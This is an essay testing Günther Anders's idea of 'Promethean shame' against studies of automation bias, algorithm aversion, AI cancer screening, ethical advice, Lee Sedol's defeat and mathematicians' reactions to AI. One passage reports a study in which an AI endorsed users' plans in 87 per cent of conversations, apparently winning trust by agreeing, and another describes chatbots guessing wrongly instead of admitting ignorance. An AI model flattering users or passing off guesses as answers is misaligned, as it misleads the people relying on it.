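Suppose a vet has to decide from X-rays whether each of a hundred dogs has swallowed something that needs an operation. Software gets 90 of the cases right and she gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so the software is no more likely to be wrong on the cases she gets wrong than on any others. Both are then right in 72 cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 100), only the software is right in 18, only the vet is right in 8, and both are wrong in 2.

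| Who is right | Number of dogs |
|---|---|
| Both | 72 |
| Only the software | 18 |
| Only the vet | 8 |
| Neither | 2 |

If the vet always follows the software, she gets 90 cases right. If she could pick the right answer whenever at least one of them had it, she would get 98. Their answers differ for 26 dogs, and the software is right about 18 of those, or 69 per cent. So if she has only the X-ray to go on, she should follow the software every time their answers differ.

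Under that policy, the vet changes her mind in eight cases where she had been right and the software was wrong. Anyone who studied her decisions would correctly count these as overreliance. Someone who saw only those cases might conclude that she was in awe of the machine, though she had chosen the best policy open to her. This matters when interpreting the experiments on automation bias.

She might try to show some independence by sometimes overruling the software. If she does so in a random share *p* of the disagreements, she gets 90 − 10*p* cases right on average. In line with Raz's argument, she does worse the more often she overrules it, getting 85 right if she does so in half the disagreements and 80 if she always trusts herself.

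To get more than 90 right, she has to know something about *which* cases the software gets wrong. Perhaps she is confident in 10 of the 26 disagreements and is right in 6 of those. If she overrules the software in those 10 cases and follows it in the other 16, she gets 92 right. She will still have accepted two of the software's errors that her own answers would have corrected, and rejected four of its correct answers.

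Sometimes the vet has better evidence than a feeling that the software is wrong. Suppose the X-ray software reports a sock in a dog's stomach, and the owner rings to say he has found the sock behind the sofa. Like the broken leg in Meehl's example, this fact justifies overriding the prediction. If she operates anyway, she can't defend herself by saying that the software is usually right. The same goes if the X-ray carries another dog's name. A reasonable policy of following the machine includes checking for such evidence, and a person who no longer checks is relying on the machine more than the figures justify.

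The number eight also depends on the errors being independent, and often they aren't, because a blurred X-ray is hard for everybody. If the software's ten errors all fall among the vet's twenty, she is never right when it is wrong. Always following it still gives 90 correct answers, but an observer finds no overreliance. If none of their errors coincide, the observer finds ten cases of overreliance. The vet's policy and her feelings about the software are the same in both situations, so the observer can't infer her attitude from the number of cases alone.

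The example leaves out two things that would matter in a real clinic. It counts an unnecessary operation and a missed blockage as one error each, but the missed blockage may kill the dog. And a vet who follows the software for ten years may lose the skill that made her right in 80 cases, along with the ability to notice when the software is wrong. Anders's worry about human competence is reasonable when it concerns this loss of skill. The vet would need to keep practising, perhaps by reading every tenth X-ray before she sees the software's answer.

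### Cancer screening, acne cream and guessing

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a real instance of the vet's problem. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each set of X-rays. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk, so that one radiologist could read most of the low-risk ones and two could read the riskiest, with the software's marks to help them. Interim results had already shown a 44 per cent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report.

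Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

This hardly seems a defeat for humanity, since the women and their doctors both wanted cancers found early and the software helped. However, the trial tested a whole way of organising screening, in which radiologists still read the X-rays. So it does not show that a radiologist who sees a tumour should ignore it because the risk score is low.

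A health service could go further than this and still be cautious. Suppose it lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Anders mocked the computer's *idée fixe*, the fixed point of view its operators build in, which limits what it can take into account. In the acne scheme, that limit is a safety measure. The people who set up the scheme chose which decisions the AI may make, and it cannot prescribe strong tablets however confident its output is. They also required it to prove reliable before it could make decisions independently, much as a hospital does with a junior doctor.

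These stages would catch common mistakes better than rare ones. If one patient in 500 has a serious reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, the chance of seeing no such case is about 82 per cent in the first 100 patients and 37 per cent in the first 500. Giving a program more freedom after a good start is sensible, but a few hundred patients would be far too few to justify it for a dangerous drug.

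People who use general chatbots rarely have even this much information. A chatbot that lacks an answer may respond "I don't know" or guess. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first responds "I don't know" 18 times and guesses wrong twice, while the second responds "I don't know" 8 times and guesses wrong 12 times.

Both get the same number right, but a user has better reason to defer to the first. When it has no answer, she usually finds out and can look elsewhere. The second more often gives her a wrong answer, which may look the same as a right one. She may reasonably believe that the second is more accurate than she is overall and still have no way to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, which the vet needs to do to beat 90.

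### When nobody can check the answer

Doctors can measure the accuracy of breast screening because missed cancers show up later. No such test exists for a decision about what is fair or worth fighting for, and even decisions that seem technical can contain a moral one. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, by the philosopher Susienka, gives the example of a bank that uses AI to judge borrowers. The bank mainly wants to avoid bad loans, so it may prefer a program that turns away many people who would have repaid. Whether that program is "better" than a loan officer depends on how much a refused borrower matters, and somebody had to decide that before the program could run.

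The same difficulty arises with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants in American courts are to reoffend. Susienka reports that it wrongly marked black defendants as dangerous more often than white defendants, and wrongly marked white defendants as safe more often than black defendants. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms. Much of the dispute, she observes, is about what the two sides mean by fairness, and a court cannot decide which meaning to adopt by collecting more data.

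Susienka's main argument would stand even if an AI always reached the same conclusions as human experts. She thinks that a person facing life in prison is owed a decision by someone who understands what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who only reads out a program's sentence has not borne it, even if the sentence is correct. In her view this wrongs the defendant and also diminishes the judge, who gives up a capacity that belongs to a responsible adult. She thus defends part of what Anders said about MacArthur, that a good answer does not make up for having asked a machine.

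An obvious remedy is to have a human check the program's decision and sign it. Susienka doubts that many would dare to overrule the program, and she quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame.

Susienka's argument is stronger for judges than for doctors. A woman who has found a lump mostly wants to know whether it is cancer, and her doctor can accept a machine's reading of the scan and still talk with her in person about what to do. Even in court, recognition may matter less than a correct verdict. If an attentive judge sends an innocent man to prison, he may wish he had been tried by a program that would have cleared him. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases and wants the public to work out which.

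Raz also allowed for such cases, adding in later work that deference is justified only where getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself. Few people would let a program choose whom they marry, even if the couples it matched stayed together longer. A decision to go to war probably belongs in the same class, because the citizens who will live with the war or die in it want to be able to vote out whoever made the decision. Truman could overrule MacArthur because he held elected office, and he would have had that authority even if MacArthur had understood the war better.

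Some philosophers think that moral questions have right answers. If so, a machine could in principle find those answers more reliably than people do. But nobody could compile a record of its accuracy, as Meehl did for his formulas, because people would first have to agree on the right answers. They could test the machine on easy cases, such as whether slavery is wrong, and a good score would be somewhat reassuring. But it would be little evidence of how well the machine handles the hard cases people want help with.

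One part of Anders's account is out of date. His computer could not process the question of whether a war was just, so people left it out. A present-day chatbot will write several fluent paragraphs on that question, including the main objections. People can now hand over even the questions that calculation can't settle, which makes the loss of competence more serious than Anders had reason to expect, at least for people who skip to the conclusion. Someone who weighs the chatbot's arguments as she would a friend's, and changes her mind because one of them is good, has not deferred to it.

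A president in Truman's position could ask an AI how likely China was to retaliate, and his staff could check how accurate the AI's earlier forecasts had been. If he then asked whether South Korea was worth the risk, his staff would have no such record to check, so he would have to read the AI's reasons and decide whether he believed them.

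## Whether people rank machines above themselves

Anders's argument starts from T.'s belief that the exhibition machines ranked above him, as his ancestors had believed of people of higher birth. This goes beyond believing that the machines were good at something. A farmhand who ploughed far better than the lord who owned the field might still take off his hat when the lord rode past, because he thought the lord was a higher kind of person. Someone who calls a plumber thinks he is better than she is at mending pipes, but usually doesn't think he ranks above her.

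Psychologists have mostly studied the plumber's kind of superiority, which is being better at a task. They ask whose forecast, diagnosis or advice people prefer, and how much weight people give it. Anders's account requires people to think well of machines in this sense, since he thought machines impressed them by their quality. It also requires people to believe that machines rank above them, which is the farmhand's kind of belief. A person can consistently prefer a program's forecasts without believing that the program ranks above them.

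### Guessing weights and betting on forecasts

In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then guess again after receiving advice. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged those guesses. The first group moved 45 per cent of the way from their first guess towards the advice, and the second group moved 30 per cent. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore have moved to 152 in the first group or 149 in the second.

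The researchers called this effect algorithm appreciation, meaning that people give the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. They found it again when people predicted the chart positions of songs and even how attractive one stranger would find another. They also asked 119 academics to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected people to prefer human advice.

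Participants trusted an algorithm more than they trusted strangers, but they trusted themselves more than either. In a later version of the experiment, Logg and colleagues explained that the algorithm had drawn on the guesses of 314 people. Participants would have done best to replace their own guess with the algorithm's figure. They moved only 34 per cent of the way towards it, which means they gave their own guess about twice as much weight as the pooled guesses. This is hard to reconcile with a general feeling of inferiority to machines.

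Another of their experiments, in which 403 people chose whose estimate would decide their bonus, offers Anders more support. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, and 66 per cent did when the alternative was their own. That majority ranked the machine above themselves, but only at estimating how many airline passengers had departed from an American state, a skill few people pride themselves on. They also chose before making an estimate, so they had no guess of their own to be attached to.

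The airline task comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The paper's title is the usual name for preferring human judgment even when a machine is known to be more accurate. In five experiments, 2,367 people forecast either airline traffic or the success of business students. A statistical model made the same forecasts and did better in every experiment. In the airline task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Participants then bet on either the model or a human forecaster, who in most of the experiments was the participant.

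In all four experiments that tested this, people who had watched the model at work were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In three of the four, this was true even of people who had watched the model beat the human.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Logg's participants never saw their algorithm make a mistake. People who know nothing about a model tend to expect a lot from it. In Dietvorst's largest experiment, participants with no experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The model actually placed 6, and the participants placed 2.

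Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments, but seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Anders's assembly-line worker does the opposite, blaming his own hands rather than the conveyor belt.

People may not choose a machine even when they believe it is better. Chicago Booth's *Why we prefer human judgment* describes another of Dietvorst's studies, in which people stuck with human forecasts although they expected the algorithm to do better. The researchers had told them that the algorithm usually fell short of the goal they needed to reach. A human forecaster would have fallen short more often, but people treated human judgment as the default and asked only whether the algorithm was good enough to replace it.

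### What people think they are better at

In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 206 people to compare themselves with a model on eight aspects of judging students. They answered on a scale from 1 (the model was much better) to 5 (the participant was much better).

| Ability | Average score | Whom participants favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing information consistently | 2.33 | The model |
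| Avoiding obvious mistakes | 2.68 | The model |
| Weighing a candidate's qualities appropriately | 2.98 | Neither |
| Detecting exceptions | 3.55 | Themselves |
| Treating each student individually | 3.60 | Themselves |
| Finding underappreciated candidates | 3.74 | Themselves |
| Getting better with practice | 3.85 | Themselves |
| Learning from mistakes | 3.91 | Themselves |

Participants thought the model was consistent and that they themselves could learn. Anders's air force instructor had thought people were rigid compared with machines, but he meant machines that engineers keep rebuilding. These participants were judging a formula that would not change during the experiment. Today's chatbots correct themselves when users object, so people might now be less sure that learning is their own strength.

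More recently, Osborne and Bailey (2025) asked in *Me vs. the machine?* whose advice people wanted, rather than who was more able. Their 283 participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (advice from an AI) to 100 (advice from a human). On average, they leaned towards the AI on only one of ten topics, technology, which averaged 46. The averages were 54 for cooking, 63 for finance and 81 for relationships.

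### A small and shrinking preference for people

By 2025, three teams had combined the results of experiments of this kind. They report Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results and found a slight preference for humans over AI (*d* = 0.15). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades and found a preference of 0.21. That preference had almost disappeared in the most recent years studied, especially when people judged competence. If the trend has continued, the average person may now slightly prefer AI.

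An average over so many tasks depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore sorted 442 results by whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they think the task requires treating people as individuals. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for individual treatment, with a *d* of 0.27. Otherwise they preferred humans, with a *d* of 0.50. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people prefer AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they prefer humans.

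People judge machines task by task, as they do when choosing a plumber, and they want more than ability from whoever interviews them for a job. Someone who thought machines were a higher class of being would presumably respect them as job interviewers too.

However, there is little evidence on the cases that favour Anders. Of the 287 results that Li and colleagues combined, only 21 came from cases in which people clearly regarded the AI as more capable than a human, and acceptance was considerably higher in those. Most of this research therefore describes how people treated machines they had no particular reason to look up to, and there are many more reasons now than in 2015.

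The teams also disagree about robots, the machines most like those T. saw. Qin's team found that people favoured AI more when it had a physical form, but Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to robots.

### Better than whom?

Nearly all of these studies compare a machine with another person rather than with the participant. A patient who prefers a program to her doctor may already have ranked the doctor above herself. In some of the studies, the human alternative is also weak.

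In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and others with another participant. They rated the AI as far more rational than the human advisers (*d* = 0.98), and more trustworthy by almost as much. But the human advisers were strangers recruited online, and they wrote 65 words on average, compared with the AI's 525. The AI also endorsed what people were planning to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the humans, so people may have rated it more highly partly because they liked being agreed with. Donations were about the same whether people talked to the AI, a human or no one.

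The machine's advantage is less clear when the human is an expert. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, found that students trying to detect AI-written news relied more on both ChatGPT and linguists than on fellow students. For financial decisions, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compared advice written in the style of an AI, a human expert and an online community. People liked the expert's style best, even without a label naming its source.

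Ethics is a harder test, because many people think machines shouldn't give ethical advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) gave GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in his New York Times column. Of the participants who saw only the dilemmas, 73 per cent wanted a human expert's advice. Among those who read both answers, 53 per cent preferred Appiah's when the sources were shown and 46 per cent when they were hidden.

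So most of the initial resistance came from underestimating how good the machine's answers would be. After reading them, people rated the machine about level with a professional philosopher. That is a high rating, but it concerns only the machine's answers.

Osborne and Bailey compared a machine with the person judging it, which is the comparison Anders's claim requires. They had people write advice about a dating problem, then rate both their own advice and ChatGPT's. When participants knew which advice was ChatGPT's, they rated the two about equal in quality and effectiveness, and their own as much more authentic. In a second experiment, participants who were told that another person had written ChatGPT's advice rated it clearly above their own in quality, at 6.01 against 5.34, and somewhat above it in effectiveness. People were readier to admit that the advice was better than theirs when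 they thought a person had written it.

One detail of the first experiment supports Anders. People who read ChatGPT's advice before writing their own rated their own as less authentic than people who wrote first did (6.18 against 6.45). The order made no significant difference when participants thought the other adviser was human. Reading ChatGPT's advice first may have unsettled people a little, but they still rated themselves a point more authentic than ChatGPT.

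### Experts look down on it

People who make a living from their skill mostly think well of themselves, though they should have the most to lose if machines humiliate people by outdoing them. Logg and colleagues repeated their experiment with 70 American national security professionals, who largely ignored advice whether it came from an algorithm or from people. When given algorithmic advice, they made less accurate forecasts than members of the public who listened to it. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, writes that clinicians often prefer their own judgment to statistical algorithms. She links this to a general habit of giving one's own opinion more weight than anyone else's.

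PsyPost's *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* reports four studies in which professional advisers were less motivated to work with clients who had also consulted an AI. The advisers minded this more than clients consulting a second human adviser. The researchers suggest that advisers regard AI as far less capable than a trained professional, so they feel insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. The advisers may also have been worried about losing business, but they could feel insulted or worried without thinking the machine is their superior.

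Experts can judge answers differently when they don't know who or what wrote them. In a pilot for the ethics study, Meincke and colleagues showed people answers from Appiah and GPT-4 without saying which was which. Laypeople chose GPT-4's in 60 per cent of cases, business students in 51 per cent, and an expert panel of academics and clergy in 56 per cent. The panel had only 11 members, so its figure could easily be due to chance, but they clearly did not dismiss the machine's answers.

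### Patients who think they are special

Anders made the unusual claim that people envy mass products for being replaceable. His example was a dying man who was sorry that the hospital kept no spare men. Research on medicine seems to show the reverse.

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people were less willing to use an automated medical provider than a human one, and would pay less for it. They attributed this to a worry that a machine would overlook what was unusual about the patient. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the patient was somebody else, or when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised.

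Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, concludes in MIT's article that people have "a fundamental desire to see themselves as unique". These patients do not want anyone to mistake them for one of many identical items. If Anders meant that people envy products for being identical, this is good evidence against him.

But a person can be unique because her illness is unlike anyone else's, or because she exists only once, which would be true even if she resembled her neighbour in every detail. Longoni and her colleagues studied the first kind of uniqueness, while Anders's patient was complaining about the second. A person can want her doctor to notice what is unusual about her case and still wish she had a spare body. The medical studies therefore provide little evidence for or against the "malaise of uniqueness".

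The resistance may also be weaker than it sounds. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the same data and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it, because they valued an accurate diagnosis more than being special.

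### Made by hand

*The Handmade Effect* (2015), by the marketing researchers Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer, found that people were more attracted to a product when they believed it was handmade. If people ranked the manufactured above the human, they might be expected to prefer factory goods. An important reason for the attraction was that a handmade product seemed to contain its maker's love. People would pay more for a handmade present if they wanted to express love, but not if they wanted the product that worked best.

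The buyers thus distinguished between the two kinds of superiority. They could believe that a factory makes the better kettle and still think a handmade bowl was worth more as a wedding present. The study shows that being handmade can raise a thing's value, which fits poorly with a theory that people are embarrassed by their own hands. But it doesn't test whether people think it is better to be made than born, because a handmade bowl is also made.

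Labels have a similar effect on words and pictures. In another experiment, Osborne and Bailey gave everyone the same dating advice from ChatGPT, but told some that ChatGPT had written it and others that a person had. Those told it was ChatGPT's rated it less effective, lower in quality and, above all, less authentic. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues did the same with pictures in *Humans versus AI* (2023). An AI had produced every picture, but people liked the ones with a "human-created" label more, and thought them more profound and worth more.

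Labelling advice as human or AI doesn't always matter much. Aydin and Malle, in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, found that an AI's advice persuaded people as strongly as a human's, and they suggest that people judge the advice and the adviser separately. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a combined analysis of studies comparing human and AI advice. People rated the two equally when they only had to assess the advice, but preferred the human's when they had to decide whether to follow it.

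Anders could reply that people rate the machine's work lower out of jealousy, because they feel threatened by it, which may be true. But if he counts both admiration and contempt for machines as proof that people rank them higher, no rating could be evidence against his claim.

### A higher kind of being

All the studies so far measure whether people think a machine's output is good, or whether they would like to use it. Some also measure what people value in human work besides its quality, but none measures rank in the farmhand's sense.

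An older survey, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, came closer to testing whether people rank machines above themselves. Participants compared the minds of characters including an adult, a baby, a dog, a robot and God. Their answers fell along two scales, *experience* (such as the ability to feel hunger or pain) and *agency* (such as self-control and planning). People placed the robot well below an adult on both. This counts against Anders's view, although the robot was a sociable, toy-like machine with large eyes, and nobody in 2007 had talked to anything like a present-day chatbot.

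The same survey suggests how his claim could come true. People rated God high on agency and very low on experience, so they evidently did not think a great mind must be able to feel hunger. If people come to credit machines with much more agency but still no feelings, they will be placing machines nearer to God than to themselves. T.'s reverence would then be easier to understand, though people need not revere something just because it plans better than they do.

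The farmhand took off his hat to a man who could not plough, so a direct test would ask people about a machine that is worse than they are at the task. Researchers could show them a robot that keeps dropping the cups it is meant to stack, and ask whether they still think it is a better thing to be than a person. If T. ranks machines above himself, he should say yes.

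## What people feel when a machine outdoes them

People who think a machine is better than they are at something may not feel much about it, but Anders thought they felt shame. When listeners told him they had never observed this shame, he agreed that they probably hadn't. He explained that ordinary shame arises between people, so somebody is there to see it, but nobody sees the shame of a person alone with a machine. Ashamed people also try to disappear, which makes their shame hard to notice.

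Since ashamed people can't disappear, they become ashamed of their shame. A man who blushes draws attention to whatever made him blush, and then he is ashamed of blushing as well. In the end he hides the shame instead of the blemish, by acting indifferent or swaggering. Anders compared him to someone who wears a torn dress so confidently that the tear might as well not exist. He added that the ashamed person often fools himself too.

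People probably do hide shame, as Anders thought. In *The Spontaneous Expression of Pride and Shame* (2008), the psychologists Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto studied photographs of judo competitors at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Losers who had been blind from birth tended to slump their shoulders and narrow their chests, wherever they came from. Sighted losers from individualistic, mostly Western countries did so less. Tracy and Matsumoto suggested that these sighted athletes were suppressing a display of shame because their cultures disapprove of it. With a good comparison, researchers can still find traces of the shame people hide.

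### What would count against Anders

Anders made no such comparison. He counted silence, indifference and swagger as possible signs of shame, so a visitor to the exhibition could probably have done nothing to show that he was not ashamed.

Suppose that 10 of 100 visitors are ashamed. Eight of those 10 put their hands behind their backs, but so do 36 of the other 90, because it is a comfortable way to stand. Only 8 of the 44 visitors with hidden hands, or 18 per cent, are ashamed. The gesture is some evidence of shame, since it raises the chance from 10 per cent to 18, but Anders would still be wrong about most of the people he picked out.

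Anders could add indifference and swagger to his list of signs of shame, but he couldn't add every behaviour. If ashamed visitors are more likely than others to do everything on the list, they must be less likely to do something else. Perhaps they seldom ask the guide how the machine works, or try it themselves and laugh when it beats them. Anders never named such a behaviour. If he had, visitors who showed it would count as evidence against his claim.

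Günther Anders's descriptions of Promethean shame suggest four signs. Ashamed people would hide, fall silent, avoid comparing themselves with the machine, and wish to be altered to be more like it. The first three are weak evidence, because people also hide from competitors and fall silent when they are sad. The wish to be altered is more distinctive. All four would be better evidence if they grew stronger as machines improved, and if they appeared even when no other person was watching and no job was at stake.

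### Losing a job to a robot

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) came close to measuring what Anders described. They asked people to imagine a firm replacing its staff with other people or with robots. Workplace Insight (2019) reported that 67 per cent preferred human replacements when the jobs belonged to somebody else, but only 40 per cent did when their own job was at risk.

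Self-threat, a threat to a person's sense of worth, explained the reversal. People felt less of it when they imagined losing their job to a machine than to a person, but they worried more about their economic future. In an announcement by the Technical University of Munich (2019), Fuchs concluded that people who have lost a job to a robot need new skills more than help with their self-esteem. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* quotes the researchers' hope that retraining would reduce "perceptions of skill obsolescence". Obsolescence is also Anders's theme, but here it means having skills that no employer will pay for, which is a reason for fear.

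The psychologist Leon Festinger had suggested an explanation in 1954, when he argued that people compare themselves mainly with others whose abilities are close to their own. A worker who loses her job to a colleague can ask what he has that she lacks, but a robot is too different from her for that question to hurt much. Anders claimed that people had begun to compare themselves with devices anyway, but most of these participants apparently had not.

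The participants were only imagining the loss, though, and in 2019 few of them probably pictured a machine that wrote better than they did. The researchers also asked about anger, frustration and sadness rather than shame. And a robot may take someone's job because it is cheap, whether or not it does the job better.

In a series of experiments reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (2025), Taly Reich and Jacob Teeny showed people creative work and told them that either an AI or a person had made it. People who thought an AI had made it became more confident of their own creative ability. Reich and Teeny attribute this to people's low opinion of AI as a creator, which makes the comparison flattering. The reaction is closer to pride than shame, but the experiments are weak evidence about how people feel when they know that a machine is better than they are.

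### Lee Sedol

In March 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. Many experts had expected the board game to remain difficult for computers for another decade. After the third game, which settled the match, Lee apologised to the public and insisted that he had lost, not humanity.

The Go player Lee Sedol retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He attributed his only victory over AlphaGo, which commentators had celebrated for one brilliant move, to a bug in the program. In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AI had in a sense meant that his "entire world was collapsing", and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

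Lee's refusal to take credit for his win sounds like a man judging himself by the machine's standard. But he did not hide afterward. He kept playing professionally for more than three years, and for his farewell match he chose to play another program, HanDol, in public, and lost again, two games to one. He had also been in a dispute with the Korean professionals' association since 2016, which may have made it easier to retire. He apologized to his supporters and may well have felt some shame before them. Later, he mostly described grief at the loss of a game he had learned as an art, and of the hope of being the best at it.

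Other professionals reacted differently. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but after AlphaGo it rose noticeably, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before.

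The players were training to meet a machine's standard, which Anders might call human engineering. But they were still playing against one another for prizes, and a program that shows which moves were bad is very useful for that. A player too ashamed to compare his moves with the program's would have learned nothing from it.

### Programmers who miss the work

In February 2026 the programmer Greg Knauss published an essay called "Lose Myself", which is quoted at length in *Greg Knauss Is Losing Himself* (2026). He described becoming expendable as machines learned to do what had been "the exclusive domain of skull meat". He concluded that nothing he did or could do mattered.

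This sounds very like Anders's Prometheus asking who he is anyway. But Knauss did not admire the machine. He said only that it did the job "adequately", and as for whether its code was any good, he said he didn't know and that nobody looked at code anyway. In another passage, which Gruber (2026) quotes, he contrasted a factory-made snack cake with a baker's chocolate gâteau and said that the care and intimacy of the work changed its nature. His preference for the baker's cake shows that he was not ashamed of being born rather than manufactured.

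Knauss grieved over losing the fun of making software. Mueller (2026), who also makes software, quotes him as saying that "the act of creation was the exciting part". Mueller had some of the same trouble and wondered, now that anybody could put an app together, "what's the point of me?" He cheered himself up by taking pride in still having ideas and the discipline to finish things.

Other programmers expressed similar feelings. Lawson (2026) titled an essay *We mourn our craft*. In *You had a story*, Lawson (2026) recalled the pleasure of telling people at a party that you were a programmer and seeing their eyes light up. Willison (2026) quoted Jeremy Scheff's obituary for programming, in which Scheff remembered being paid to solve puzzles that regular people couldn't and said that those people "needed us."

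Of the things a person can lose when a machine outdoes her, being needed matters most. She can lose it without becoming worse at her work or thinking less of herself, much as a village blacksmith could shoe horses as well as ever after everybody had bought a car. She also loses money and other people's admiration. The blacksmith has reason to be afraid and sad, and he may also feel ashamed if he has always thought his worth depended on being useful.

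An experiment suggests that some of the lost fun has little to do with feeling inferior. In 2025, Suqing Wu and colleagues reported in *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* that people did better work with an AI's help. But when they moved on to a different task alone, they felt less motivated and more bored than people who had worked alone throughout. They may have been bored because they had let the AI do the interesting part.

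Not everyone wants to take back the work they have handed to machines. One programmer left an employer of nearly twenty years for a firm that encouraged AI, and stopped writing code at work altogether. In *2026 has been the most pivotal year in my career* (2026), the programmer reported being "happier and better for it".

### Mathematicians

Mathematicians have had less reason than programmers to doubt that the machine is good. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never again expected to prove a theorem because anyone needed him to, and that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk in Berkeley two days after the announcement,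 where a mathematician who had joined an AI company told about 150 students and academics to brace themselves, and the audience interrupted almost every slide.

Aaronson's metaphor is about rank, which was also Anders's subject. But a dethroned king may be furious about losing his position without thinking that he belongs to a lower class of being than whoever took it.

Between 17 September and 8 October, three doctoral students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, most of them in pure mathematics, and published the answers in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). They warned that the survey was not rigorous, since anyone in the field could take part and word had spread through mailing lists and group chats. Nearly everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 further problems.

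Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research and 10 per cent felt more motivated. It also reports that 86 people would be "very unhappy" if an AI solved a problem they had worked on, while 6 would be "very happy". In total, 76.5 per cent would be unhappy, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

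None of these questions is about shame. Somebody may leave because she expects universities to stop hiring, and 76 per cent thought that AI would make it harder to get a permanent job. The researchers also did not ask how people would feel if a student in another city, rather than a machine, had solved the problem. Mathematicians have long hated being beaten by a rival, and the findings of Granulo and colleagues suggest that losing to a person might hurt their self-esteem more than losing to a machine.

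The written answers say more about feelings. Brandenberger and colleagues printed about half of them, chosen at random.

| What a respondent described | Nearest feeling |
|---|---|
| Being afraid to share unfinished work, in case someone has an AI solve the problem first | Fear of loss |
| Worrying that an AI could now quickly reproduce papers that took countless hours | Grief, and some hurt pride |
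| Publishing write-ups of proofs an AI had found, and not being proud of them | Absence of pride |
| Finding it insulting when professors hand over AI proofs to check | Hurt pride |
| Letting an AI explain hard papers, and feeling stupider for it | Possibly shame, with fear of losing a skill |
| Using AI "shamefully" and only when alone, until colleagues agree about what it can do | Shame or embarrassment before colleagues |

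In the printed answers, only the last respondent uses a word for shame, and that respondent was hiding the use of a machine. None of the respondents who used a machine said that it made them ashamed of having a human mind, or that they wished for a mind more like it. The person who felt stupider wanted to be able to struggle through a paper unaided again.

The most useful response for judging Anders came from the insulted mathematician, who complained that checking proofs for an AI turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". The mathematician was protesting against being treated as a cog, whereas T. would have been glad of the job. Most of the respondents seem to agree with the mathematician. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), more than half would rather leave than spend their careers explaining proofs that machines had found.

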